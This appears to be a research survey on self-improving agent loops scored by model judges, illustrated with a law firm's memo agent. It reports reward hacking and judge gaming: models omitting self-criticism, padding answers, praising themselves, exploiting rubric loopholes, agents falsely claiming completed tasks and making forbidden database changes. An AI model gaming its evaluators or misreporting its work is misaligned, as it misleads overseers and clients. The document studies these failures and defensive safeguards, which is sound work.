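A rule that keeps an edit whenever the score doesn't drop will also keep edits that do nothing. The prompt gets longer, and new instructions may conflict with old ones. In one of Wahi's systems, four test cases timed out because the agent kept trying to read files it had no access to. The prompt already had an instruction to read a reference file. Adding an instruction below it not to read inaccessible files fixed two of the cases. The other two worked only after a rewritten version went above the old instruction and explicitly overrode it.

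Most of Wahi's sets had fewer than 20 cases, so the report can't establish how common these failures are. But it explains how each one happened, and in most of them the score went up.

### Whether the prompt reveals the gaming

One advantage of changing a prompt instead of a model's weights is that people can read the result. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested whether a prompt that leads a model to exploit a flawed reward also describes the exploit. They used three tasks:

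- **Multiple-choice questions.** Half of the questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward went to the hinted answer.
- **Delusional ideas.** Users asked whether a delusional idea was true. The reward favoured agreement if the user trusted AI, but a sensible answer if the user was sceptical.
- **Word chains.** The model had to link words through common phrases and list possible flaws in its own answer. A judge read the whole response, so admitting flaws could lower the score.

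The word chains are closest to the law firm's situation. If the judge gives lower scores to memos that express doubts, the agent may learn to leave those doubts out.

Biddulph and Carroll optimised a Qwen model in two ways, by rewriting its prompt with GEPA and by training its weights. When the model exploited a reward often, the strategy appeared more consistently in the GEPA prompts than in the trained models' written reasoning. The prompts also tended to describe it in detail, while the reasoning usually mentioned it only in passing.

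A language model then removed the lines that described the exploit. The agent exploited the flawed reward less, so its score on that reward fell, but its true score rose. The editing model knew which exploit to look for, so it had an easier job than a partner reading an unfamiliar prompt.

The comparison somewhat favours prompts. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning, so the trained models did not need to write them down. Most of the GEPA runs also asked the optimising model to look for exploits, because it seemed to avoid suggesting them. A separate test suggests that even without that request, prompts are still easier to monitor.

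Some exploits don't appear in the prompt. In an earlier version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised itself whatever its instructions were, so the prompt didn't need an instruction against self-criticism. In rare cases, prompts also led to exploitation without describing it.

Some of Wahi's failures would have been easier to spot than others. Anyone reading the judge's prompt would notice that the rubric was missing. The preamble of stock phrases would also be visible, but a reader could mistake it for house style. The final prompt would not show that the tax rules had been deleted, so the firm would have to compare it with the previous version to find out.

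Length also makes prompts harder to check. Biddulph and Carroll found that optimised prompts could often be cut substantially without lowering the reward, and that cutting sometimes raised it. The instructions describing the exploits remained, which makes a shortened prompt easier to review.

### Storing lessons from judged work

An agent can also improve by saving lessons from past tasks in its memory. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ReasoningBank* with agents that browse websites and fix software. After each task, the same model that runs the agent acts as a judge and labels the attempt a success or a failure. The model then writes at most three lessons about what worked or what to avoid. When a new task arrives, the system finds similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

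On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, this raised models' success rates by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, going from 40.5% to 48.8%. The benchmark determines success separately from the judge, so the judge's opinion didn't inflate these gains. Adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised Gemini's success rate on shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%.

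The memory helped even though the judge's labels were right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. If the judge was equally likely to err in either direction, about a quarter of the attempts it labelled successes were failures. To test how much these errors mattered, Ouyang and colleagues randomly flipped some of the true labels. Success rates were similar when 70% to 90% of the labels were correct, and highest when all were correct.

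They conclude that the method is robust to a judge's mistakes, but they tested only random ones. A judge that always overlooked the same fault would keep labelling work with that fault a success, and the memory would fill with lessons recommending that kind of work. The main results are more reassuring because they used a real judge, with whatever biases it had, but the tasks had checkable outcomes. The gains may not carry over to client memos, where the agent and judge can make the same mistake about what makes a memo good.

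*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined tasks that agents said they had completed but hadn't. Model judges systematically missed these false claims, while a simple classifier could catch them. A memory that relied on such a judge would store the failures as successes.

Anthropic released a related feature called dreaming as a research preview in May 2026. At scheduled times, the system reviews an agent's past sessions and memory, looks for recurring mistakes and useful patterns, and reorganises the memory. Customers can let it make the changes automatically or review them first. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't explain how the system identifies which sessions went well.

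Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, reports that dreaming raised its agents' completion rates about sixfold in its tests. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, the original rate must have been below about 17%. The lessons included workarounds for particular file types and tools, which are easy to confirm by checking whether the file opens. This is good evidence that memory can help agents finish legal work, but not that it improves the quality of that work.

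### How wrong lessons spread

A lesson can be wrong even when the judge's label is right, because the agent may misunderstand why it failed. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reports, from a manual inspection of stored lessons, that Qwen3.5-27B overlooked or invented the cause of the failure in 46.5% of memory updates on one benchmark and 53.2% on another. Stronger models generally made fewer errors. The agents in this study learned only from failures, so the rates may not apply to systems that also learn from successes.

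Chance can also mislead an agent. If a careless memo happens to pass, the agent may credit a habit that had nothing to do with the result. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites research on how errors and luck get into the memories agents write for themselves. One finding is that agents follow retrieved experiences closely, so they may copy a bad example just as readily as a good one.

Other lessons are true but too broad. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compared agents with and without each new lesson and found that many lessons helped on similar tasks but did harm where they didn't apply. Vague, general lessons did more damage than specific ones. "Put the recommendation first" is good advice for a client memo, but in a letter to the supplier's lawyers it could reveal the client's position. Adding lessons one after another also let errors build up, especially when the system kept any lesson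 that improved the task it came from. The paper proposes testing each lesson on similar, borderline and older tasks before storing it.

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) argues that when an agent's memory ranks lessons by a judge's scores, the agent retrieves and reinforces the ones it has overrated most. The same selection effect makes the highest-scoring of eight memos look better than it is, but here the agent also applies the lesson it selects to later tasks.

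Recalibrating the scores can't fix this, because an overrated lesson and a good one with the same score would still be tied afterwards. To tell them apart, the firm needs new evidence about each lesson, and a second judge that overrates the same lessons won't provide it.

Wrong lessons can also produce more wrong lessons. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an error that affects later work and one that the agent writes into its memory again. Suppose the firm's agent stores the rule that clauses like clause 14 are settled law. It applies the rule in its next memo, the judge passes the memo, and the agent records a new lesson recommending the same approach. After ten such memos, the rule appears to have succeeded ten times, although every success depends on the original mistake. If a partner later deletes the first lesson, the others remain. The paper notes that errors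 need not grow this way.

*Hippo* (2026) tested a system that kept adding lessons from successes and failures without revising the old ones. The early gains faded, and the system eventually performed worse than an agent without memory. A version that was more selective about new lessons and also maintained the old ones did better in all three settings while storing far fewer lessons.

ReasoningBank also only adds lessons to its store, yet it improved results. The difference could come from how the systems write and retrieve lessons, or from the number of tasks. *Hippo* found that the harm came after an initial improvement, so a short trial could make a memory look more useful than it will be after a year. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier study in which selectively deleting bad entries improved performance by 10 percentage points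 over letting the memory grow unchecked.

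## Training a model on a judge's scores

Rewriting an agent's prompt or memory leaves its model unchanged. If the law firm runs an open-weight model, it can also train the model on the judge's verdicts, so that good habits no longer depend on written instructions. However, nobody at the firm can read the model's weights, so the firm can discover a bad habit only by reading the memos.

### How verdicts become training data

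One method trains on pairs of outputs. The model writes several memos for the same client question, the judge scores them, and the memos with the highest and lowest scores become a winner and a loser. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusts the weights to favour the winner. For each pair, it minimises

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( p(winner) / p₀(winner) ) − ln( p(loser) / p₀(loser) ) ] )

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a memo during training, p₀ is the probability it assigned before training, and β is a constant that limits how far training moves the model. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's rises from its value before training. DPO doesn't use the size of the difference in scores, so a 9 against a 3 counts the same as a 7 against a 6.

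Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. Most of the experiments below use a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often 16. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

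Suppose the model writes four memos and the judge scores them with the firm's four-line rubric. Memo D promises a refund that the contract doesn't require, and the judge misses it.

| Memo | Correct score | Correct advantage | Judge's score | Advantage used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9/14 | −0.23 | 9/14 | −0.96 |
| B | 9/14 | −0.23 | 9/14 | −0.96 |
| C | 11/14 | +1.61 | 11/14 | +0.58 |
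| D | 8/14 | −1.15 | 12/14 | +1.35 |

One wrong verdict makes training reinforce the worst memo most strongly. A random error like this matters little over a long training run, but if the judge misses such promises every time, the model will learn to make them.

### From a constitution to rubrics

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a method from Anthropic, replaced human labels for harmful answers with a model's judgments guided by a short list of written principles. It produced a relatively harmless assistant that explained its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them. Anthropic could also change the principles without collecting new labels from people.

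Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as both writer and judge. They first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. The researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the answer with the highest average score over the one with the lowest. They repeated the process with the newly trained model, so its judging could improve along with its writing.

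After the initial training, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.94% of comparisons. This rose to 15.38% after one round of training on its own verdicts and 20.44% after another. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, with no correction for length. The model didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, so Yuan and colleagues suggested that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that later researchers also had the model judge its own judgments. The paper's own method addresses the weakness in mathematics by judging each step of the reasoning.

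*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave every prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, which a language model wrote from a reference answer. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, which worked better than adding up pass/fail verdicts. Models trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, than models trained on a plain score from 1 to 10.

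A smaller experiment compared the value of the rubric with that of the reference answer.

| What the judge used in training | Trained model's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone helped about as much as a rubric alone. The law firm could therefore get much of the benefit from its partners' old memos, and it could have a model turn those memos into rubrics.

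The HealthBench gains may be inflated, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, and a model that had learned to exploit it would have scored well in both. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is safer evidence because those questions have known answers. Where part of a task has a known answer, the firm can also reward the model for getting that part right. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining mechanical checks with rubric scores did better than using either alone.

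### What a weak judge teaches

Mahmoud, Gunjal and colleagues tested whether such gains persist under stronger judges. They trained four copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, two on 12,519 medical prompts and two on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, they trained one copy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. All four runs used the same training settings.

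A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers at regular intervals but did not influence training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

A rising score can combine real improvement with exploitation of the judge's errors. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 training steps at the criteria that the judge had just started to credit:

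exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 50, and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 20 of that, the rate is 40%. Criteria that only two panel members reject don't count, so the measure is conservative.

| Field | Exploitation rate, weak judge | Exploitation rate, strong judge |
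|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The rate can rise even if the model isn't getting better at fooling its judge. If 60 new credits are deserved and 40 are not, the rate is 40%. If the deserved ones later drop to 20 because the model is running out of real improvements, the rate rises to 67%, even though there are still only 40 undeserved credits.

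When the model was trained on the weak judge's scores, those scores kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

Testing a judge before training can make it look safer than it is. The weak judge wrongly credited about two to four times as many criteria as the strong one on the untrained model's answers, and about seven times as many over the training runs. The two counts use slightly different definitions of an error, but training probably widened the difference by reinforcing answers that the weak judge overrated.

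The judges' errors fell into the three groups described earlier: accepting part of a compound requirement, treating implied content as stated, and matching the topic without checking the specific point. Training produced more errors without changing the mix. Larger versions of the medical model, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rate under the weak judge still rose by about 25 percentage points.

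### When the rubric itself is the problem

A model can also raise its score by satisfying a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare the original medical model with the one trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

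| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those that required it to be correct or to leave something out carried only 8.6%. A rubric can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every way the answer could be misleading or bloated. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and made more claims, including more incorrect ones.

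The strong judge did reduce the damage. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65.

This evidence has two weaknesses. No people rated the answers, and the instructions for judging without the rubric weren't neutral. Judges had to pay special attention to factual errors and rate a short, accurate answer above a long list with several mistakes. Most clients would probably agree with that standard, but judges with different instructions might have preferred the trained model more often.

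In the law firm's rubric, the negative criterion carries 4/14 of the weight, or 29%, a much larger share than 8.6%. But it covers only promises outside the contract, so a model could still fill its memos with irrelevant case law without losing a point.

### Why a fixed bias can't explain the divergence

In Yang and colleagues' *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the gap between the training judge's score and the reference judge's grew from 29 to 44 percentage points on medical questions. A reference judge that is stricter by a constant amount can't make one score rise while the other falls. Neither can a judge that uses only part of its scale, as long as better answers always get higher scores.

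Adding a constant bias to a judge's scores doesn't affect what the model learns under GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which rises by the same amount. If the judges' scores diverge, at least one judge's error must depend on something in the answers that changes during training.

The divergence could come from errors by either judge, but Yang and colleagues found other evidence against the training judge. Late in training, the model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question ran into the length limit. The judges' disagreements were also almost entirely one-sided. The reference judge rejected many criteria that the training judge had credited, but the reverse happened for at most 3.1% of criteria.

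### Training with a known bias

In ordinary training, researchers can't be sure which of a judge's biases the model is exploiting. Wang and colleagues solved this by adding a bias themselves. Their main judge scored each answer normally, and another judge checked for one chosen feature, such as self-praise, and added 0.5 points if it was present. The bonus was large, since they counted a normal score above 0.5 as completing the task.

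Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model in eight combinations of bias and task, and the model learned to exploit the bias in six of them. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the gap between the two scores and the feature's frequency in high-scoring answers had both passed set thresholds. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in answers that completed the task.

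| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Early odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Good wishes to the reader | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

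Within each task, the model exploited a bias sooner when the feature the judge favoured was more common in good answers. This is plausibly because training on real quality makes such features more frequent, which gives the model more chances to earn the bonus. The pattern is tentative, with only three runs per task, but it held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus. It suggests that the law firm should first test its judge for biases towards features common in good memos, such as a confident recommendation.

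In the two combinations without exploitation, the feature may have been too rare for the model to find. Exploitation seemed to spread more slowly when the feature was harder to produce. When asked directly, the model produced the required format in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format spread much more slowly once exploitation had begun.

Biases that the model learned to exploit late in training could still do the most harm. On a separate test of following instructions, the untrained model scored 31.7%. Training without a bias raised this to 33.3%, while training with the self-praise bias taught the model to praise itself and lowered its score to 23.7%. On HealthBench, the score rose from 42.8% to 47.4% without a bias and fell to 36.1% with the self-praise bias.

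Wang and colleagues also built an agent to detect exploitation from training logs. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not which part of a score came from the bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, hypothesizes what changed, and narrows down when the change began. Across the six runs, the best version's estimate of when it began was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

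### Remedies inside training

#### A stronger judge

Switching to a stronger judge reduced exploitation the most in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, but it is expensive. Their medical run required grading about a million answers, because the model went through 12,519 prompts five times and wrote 16 answers to each prompt every time. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the reference judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Developers therefore often train with a cheap judge and use a better one only for occasional checks.

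A stronger judge also can't repair the rubric. It will correctly credit every required fact in a memo that is three times too long.

#### Stopping early

If the score peaks and then declines, the developer can stop training at the peak. Finding it normally takes a reference panel, but Mahmoud and colleagues developed a measure that uses only the probabilities of the model in training. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have it write answers, and calculate how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric:

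gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

Suppose the model gives a typical token a probability of 60% with the rubric and 40% without it. The gap in log probability is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. If training raises the 40% to 50%, the gap shrinks to −0.18, because the model without the rubric now writes more as it would with it.

Under the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero partway through training, then stopped shrinking or widened again. In all four runs, that point was within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so it could not be used to tell when to stop.

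The method relies on the model writing good answers when it has the rubric. The untrained medical model did, scoring 0.75 with the panel when the rubric was in its prompt. Training under the weak judge never got it above 0.38 without the rubric. If the law firm uses the same rubric for every memo, it should put the rubric in the prompt before it considers training. Training is more useful when each question needs its own rubric, because nobody will have written one for a new client's question.

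The gap can't reveal a bad rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of the medical run, even though the panel preferred the original model to the trained one when judging without the rubric.

#### Dropping criteria at random

With a fixed rubric, a trick that satisfies a criterion such as "well organised" earns points at every training step. Yang and colleagues made such tricks less dependable by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. All answers to the same prompt in that step are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This adds almost no computation, because the judge still grades the full rubric in one call and the code discards some of the verdicts.

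The table shows the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Criteria dropped | Best score | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In both fields, the best score without dropping was higher than the score late in training with it, by ten percentage points in science. A developer who can find the peak therefore gains more by stopping there, although the best of many noisy scores is slightly inflated. Dropping criteria mainly helps if training runs too long, and a developer can also combine it with early stopping.

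Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward clear language and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the chance of dropping all three is only 12.5%. Grouping them so that they are kept or dropped together raises this to 50%. In the experiments, grouping similar criteria improved the reference scores in both fields and at every model size.

Dropping too many criteria also does harm. With 60% of them dropped, the late medical score was 0.5 points lower than with none dropped. An alternative that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most scored even lower, at 27.0%. It may have given the most weight to the criteria that the model was already learning to exploit. Yang and colleagues ran each condition once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

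#### Repairing rubrics beforehand

A developer can look for loopholes in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in repeated rounds. One model tries to write an answer that passes every criterion despite a serious defect. If another model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewing model approves the change.

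For example, if a rubric only requires an answer to name Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Adding a check of the location to the rubric fixes this.

The group tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt favoured the better answer 70.1% of the time, and the repaired ones did so 77.1% of the time. When a model described possible defects without writing a bad answer, the resulting rubrics favoured the better answer only 71.7% of the time. The repaired rubrics had hardly any more criteria, so the gain came from better criteria.

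Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. Compared with one-attempt rubrics, repaired ones raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 18.2% to 24.3% for a small, older Qwen model, but only from 41.7% to 42.4% for a newer one. The group didn't track a reference score during training, so it is unclear whether the repairs prevent a late decline.

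*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a stress test that finds loopholes in rubrics but doesn't repair them. Each question asks for a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support, and an honest answer has to say so. One question asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, although the evidence includes no trials of preventing infection. A generated rubric gave full credit on that point for answering 0.0%. A model that exploited this scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

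Across 150 questions, such attacks succeeded against 8–26% of the rubrics, depending on which model wrote them. On 45 questions chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rates were 36–98%. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced their rates on these questions from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36%, and 67% to 49%. Rubrics based on an explicit list of what the evidence did and didn't support had no failures.

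The exact rates are uncertain because a model classified which answers were dishonest. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model, the rate for one set of rubrics rose from 33% to 67% or 76%, depending on the replacement.

The law firm could easily write a rubric with this fault. If the correspondence doesn't settle whether the supplier waived the notice period, a criterion that rewards a clear yes or no will train the model to guess. To try RubricArmor's method by hand, the firm can have a junior lawyer write the worst memo that would still get full marks.

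#### Agreement among samples

A developer can also remove the judge and reward agreement among the model's own answers. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models write 64 answers to each prompt. They measured how similar the answers were with a small embedding model, which represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. After discarding outliers, they used DPO to train the model to prefer the answer most similar to the rest over the least similar one.

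They compared this with self-judging on translation and summarisation, using six models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives some of the results, measured by overlap with reference texts (BLEU for translation, ROUGE for summarisation).

| Model and task | Before training | After self-judging | After training on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, German to English | 16.1 | 3.5 | 18.0 |
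| Qwen 7B, Spanish to English | 23.7 | 25.6 | 25.5 |
| Qwen 7B, news summaries | 16.4 | 7.5 | 20.7 |
| Llama 8B, news summaries | 20.7 | 0.1 | 20.7 |

Self-judging sometimes worked as well as agreement but in other cases ruined the model. Yuan and colleagues may have avoided this because their model was much larger and had been trained to judge. Measuring agreement also took at most a few percent of the computing time of self-judging.

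Agreement is a reasonable guide when good answers resemble one another, as translations of the same sentence do. The overlap measures also favour typical wording, so they may overstate how well the method works. For client memos, agreement would reward the most ordinary draft. If most of the 64 memos treated clause 14 as settled law, the one that raised the supplier's reading could become the loser, and training would make that warning less likely in future memos.

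## Safeguards for loops that depend on a judge

The law firm can check its judge with ordinary software, other judges or its own partners. Software costs least and the partners' time costs most, but only the partners can tell whether a memo's advice is good.

### Mechanical checks that overrule the judge

After the failures described earlier, Wahi rebuilt the prompt loop so that no model makes the final decision on a change. One model diagnoses the failed cases, another drafts an edit, and a third reviews it. A coordinating agent applies the edit and runs the tests only if fixed rules allow it. These rules can block an edit even if the reviewer approved it.

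The system has five layers.

| Layer | What it does | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tests | The agent has no tools or stored results during tests | Copying of stored answers | Bad work that earns a high score honestly |
| Separate roles | The models that diagnose, draft and review can't apply changes | A model that approves and installs its own edit | Mistakes that all the models share |
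| Checks on each edit | Scripts inspect the edit before the reviewer reads it | Broken formats, oversized edits, instructions to use tools | A well-formed edit that makes the work worse |
| Held-out cases | The loop sees only the overall pass rate on them | Edits that help only on the cases used for editing | A bias of the judge that affects both sets |
| Impossible cases | No honest agent can pass them | Leaked answers | An agent that fails them on purpose |

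The scripts reject an edit that adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions, tells the agent to open files or browse, or alters the format of the agent's output. These checks add very little work. Isolation takes more work, because a memo agent that normally searches the client's correspondence would need the relevant emails in its prompt. The test would also not measure how well the agent searches.

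Wahi now recommends planting one impossible case in every test set, meaning a case that an agent can't pass by doing the work honestly. The idea came from a mistake in a set of 47 contracts, where one case required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No agent would reach that answer by reading the contract honestly, so a score of 100% revealed that agents had seen the answers. The law firm could add a question whose stored answer relies on a clause that isn't in the contract. If a memo passed, either the answers had leaked or the judge was approving anything.

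#### The record over fifty rounds

In about 50 rounds, the safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six were the edits that the reviewing model had approved but that lowered the score when tested. Three told the agent to read files or run commands. Two added more than the one example the script allowed, but the drafting model's instructions allowed three, so these rejections mainly reflected that mismatch.

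The remaining two, the judge's missing rubric and the impossible case that an agent passed, are weak evidence for the finished system. By Wahi's account, a human audit caught the missing rubric, and the impossible case was still an accident at the time.

Testing each edit was therefore the most useful safeguard, but it still depends on the judge. A mechanical rule compares the two pass rates, but for free-form work those rates come from the judge's verdicts. The preamble full of stock phrases would have passed this test because it raised the score. It would probably have raised the score on held-out cases too, since the same judge would have read them.

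A loop also needs many held-out cases. Wahi's 100-case set had 19 held-out cases, but the other held-out sets had only four to eight, so a single case changed their pass rates by 12 to 25 percentage points. Wahi doesn't hold out any cases from sets smaller than 20.

Some checks on an edit require judgment, so the reviewing model is still needed. It looks for passages of about ten words or more copied from one of the cases used for editing, and checks whether a new rule would still be right if every case in the set were replaced. For example, "Warn the client if the notice period is under 30 days" is a good rule if the number comes from the firm's policy, but it is overfitted if the number was inferred from three failed memos. A script can't tell which is true, because the rule is worded the same either way.

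#### Costs and admitted gaps

Testing used all but about 0.03% of the 45 million tokens in the 100-case run. A firm can therefore add many checks on an edit's text at little cost, and it saves money whenever one of them stops a bad edit before the tests. None of the safeguards stopped anything in that run, which Wahi describes as usual.

Wahi admits that the reviewing model is also a judge, and that it reads text written to persuade it. The scan for tool instructions recognises only the phrasings on its list. Three of the eleven kinds of failure have no mechanical remedy; one of these is a judge that ranks a typo above an illegal contract term. Wahi leaves the comparison with an ordinary loop to a companion paper, so the 13 interventions don't show how much better the final prompts were.

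### Checking the work with ordinary software

Scripts can also inspect the agent's work. Companies are turning to such checks as agents take on longer and more important tasks, according to The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents*.

Scripts work best when a rule concerns an action. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a retailer. In 11 of them, the agent made a forbidden change to the database. A model judge passed at least 10 of these, even when it had the company's policy, and a stronger judge passed six. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was expected with whether one occurred. For the memo agent, a similar rule could catch any email to a client that no lawyer had approved.

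Im also tested safeguards meant to prevent forbidden changes during the conversation, but they made no significant difference. One possible reason is that they worked from a summary that left out the order's status and whether the customer had been authenticated, so they rejected valid requests.

Scripts are less reliable for checking the content of a document. In *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), Scale AI, a company that supplies training data for AI models, had coding models write 603 checks for office tasks. All the checks gave full marks to the correct reference answers. The company then corrupted the most important number in 38 deliverables, and none of them failed. The checks still gave 25 of them a perfect score. A check caught the error in each of the other 13, but averaging reduced the penalty to between 0.4% and 10.7% of the score.

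Shi and colleagues recommend testing every check on deliberately damaged work and making essential facts pass-or-fail, so that a document with a wrong headline number fails outright. The law firm could treat the notice period this way, so that a memo that got it wrong would fail no matter how many points it earned for clarity.

A hard gate can't determine whether the advice is sound. A script can confirm that the memo mentions the supplier's reading of clause 14, but not that it explains that reading fairly, so the agent can pass by mentioning it in one empty sentence. Shi and colleagues describe weak checks that gave scores above 80% to blank templates or unedited files. Checks can also be too strict, and one gave no credit to an agent that scheduled a meeting correctly but by a slightly different method.

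Scale AI therefore starts with rubrics that professionals write, turns the criteria that software can check accurately into scripts, and leaves the rest to a judge. But when given three identical copies of one piece of work, the judge scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. It also gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5 because the text-extraction software had left out the charts. After the company added a model that could read the charts, the score rose to 0.98.

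### Panels of judges

A developer can have several judges vote, which reduces errors only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each pass 20% of bad memos. If their errors are independent, a majority vote passes about 10% of bad memos, and a rule requiring all three to approve passes 0.8%.

Now suppose that half of each judge's false passes are memos that fool all three judges, perhaps because the memos contain a plausible misreading of the contract. Requiring a majority to approve a memo lets through 13% of bad memos, and requiring all three to approve lets through 10%. Adding more judges that are fooled by the same memos cannot bring the rate below 10%.

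#### How independent the errors are

The judges' errors in the second example have a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Real judges are about as similar. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another. For each question, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

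effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × c]

where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation. For Kohli's panel, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Finding the best member requires human labels, so a panel may still be a reasonable choice for a firm that has none. Kohli acknowledges that panels did better than single judges in earlier work by Verga and colleagues, but argues that this work compared panels with the average judge instead of the best one.

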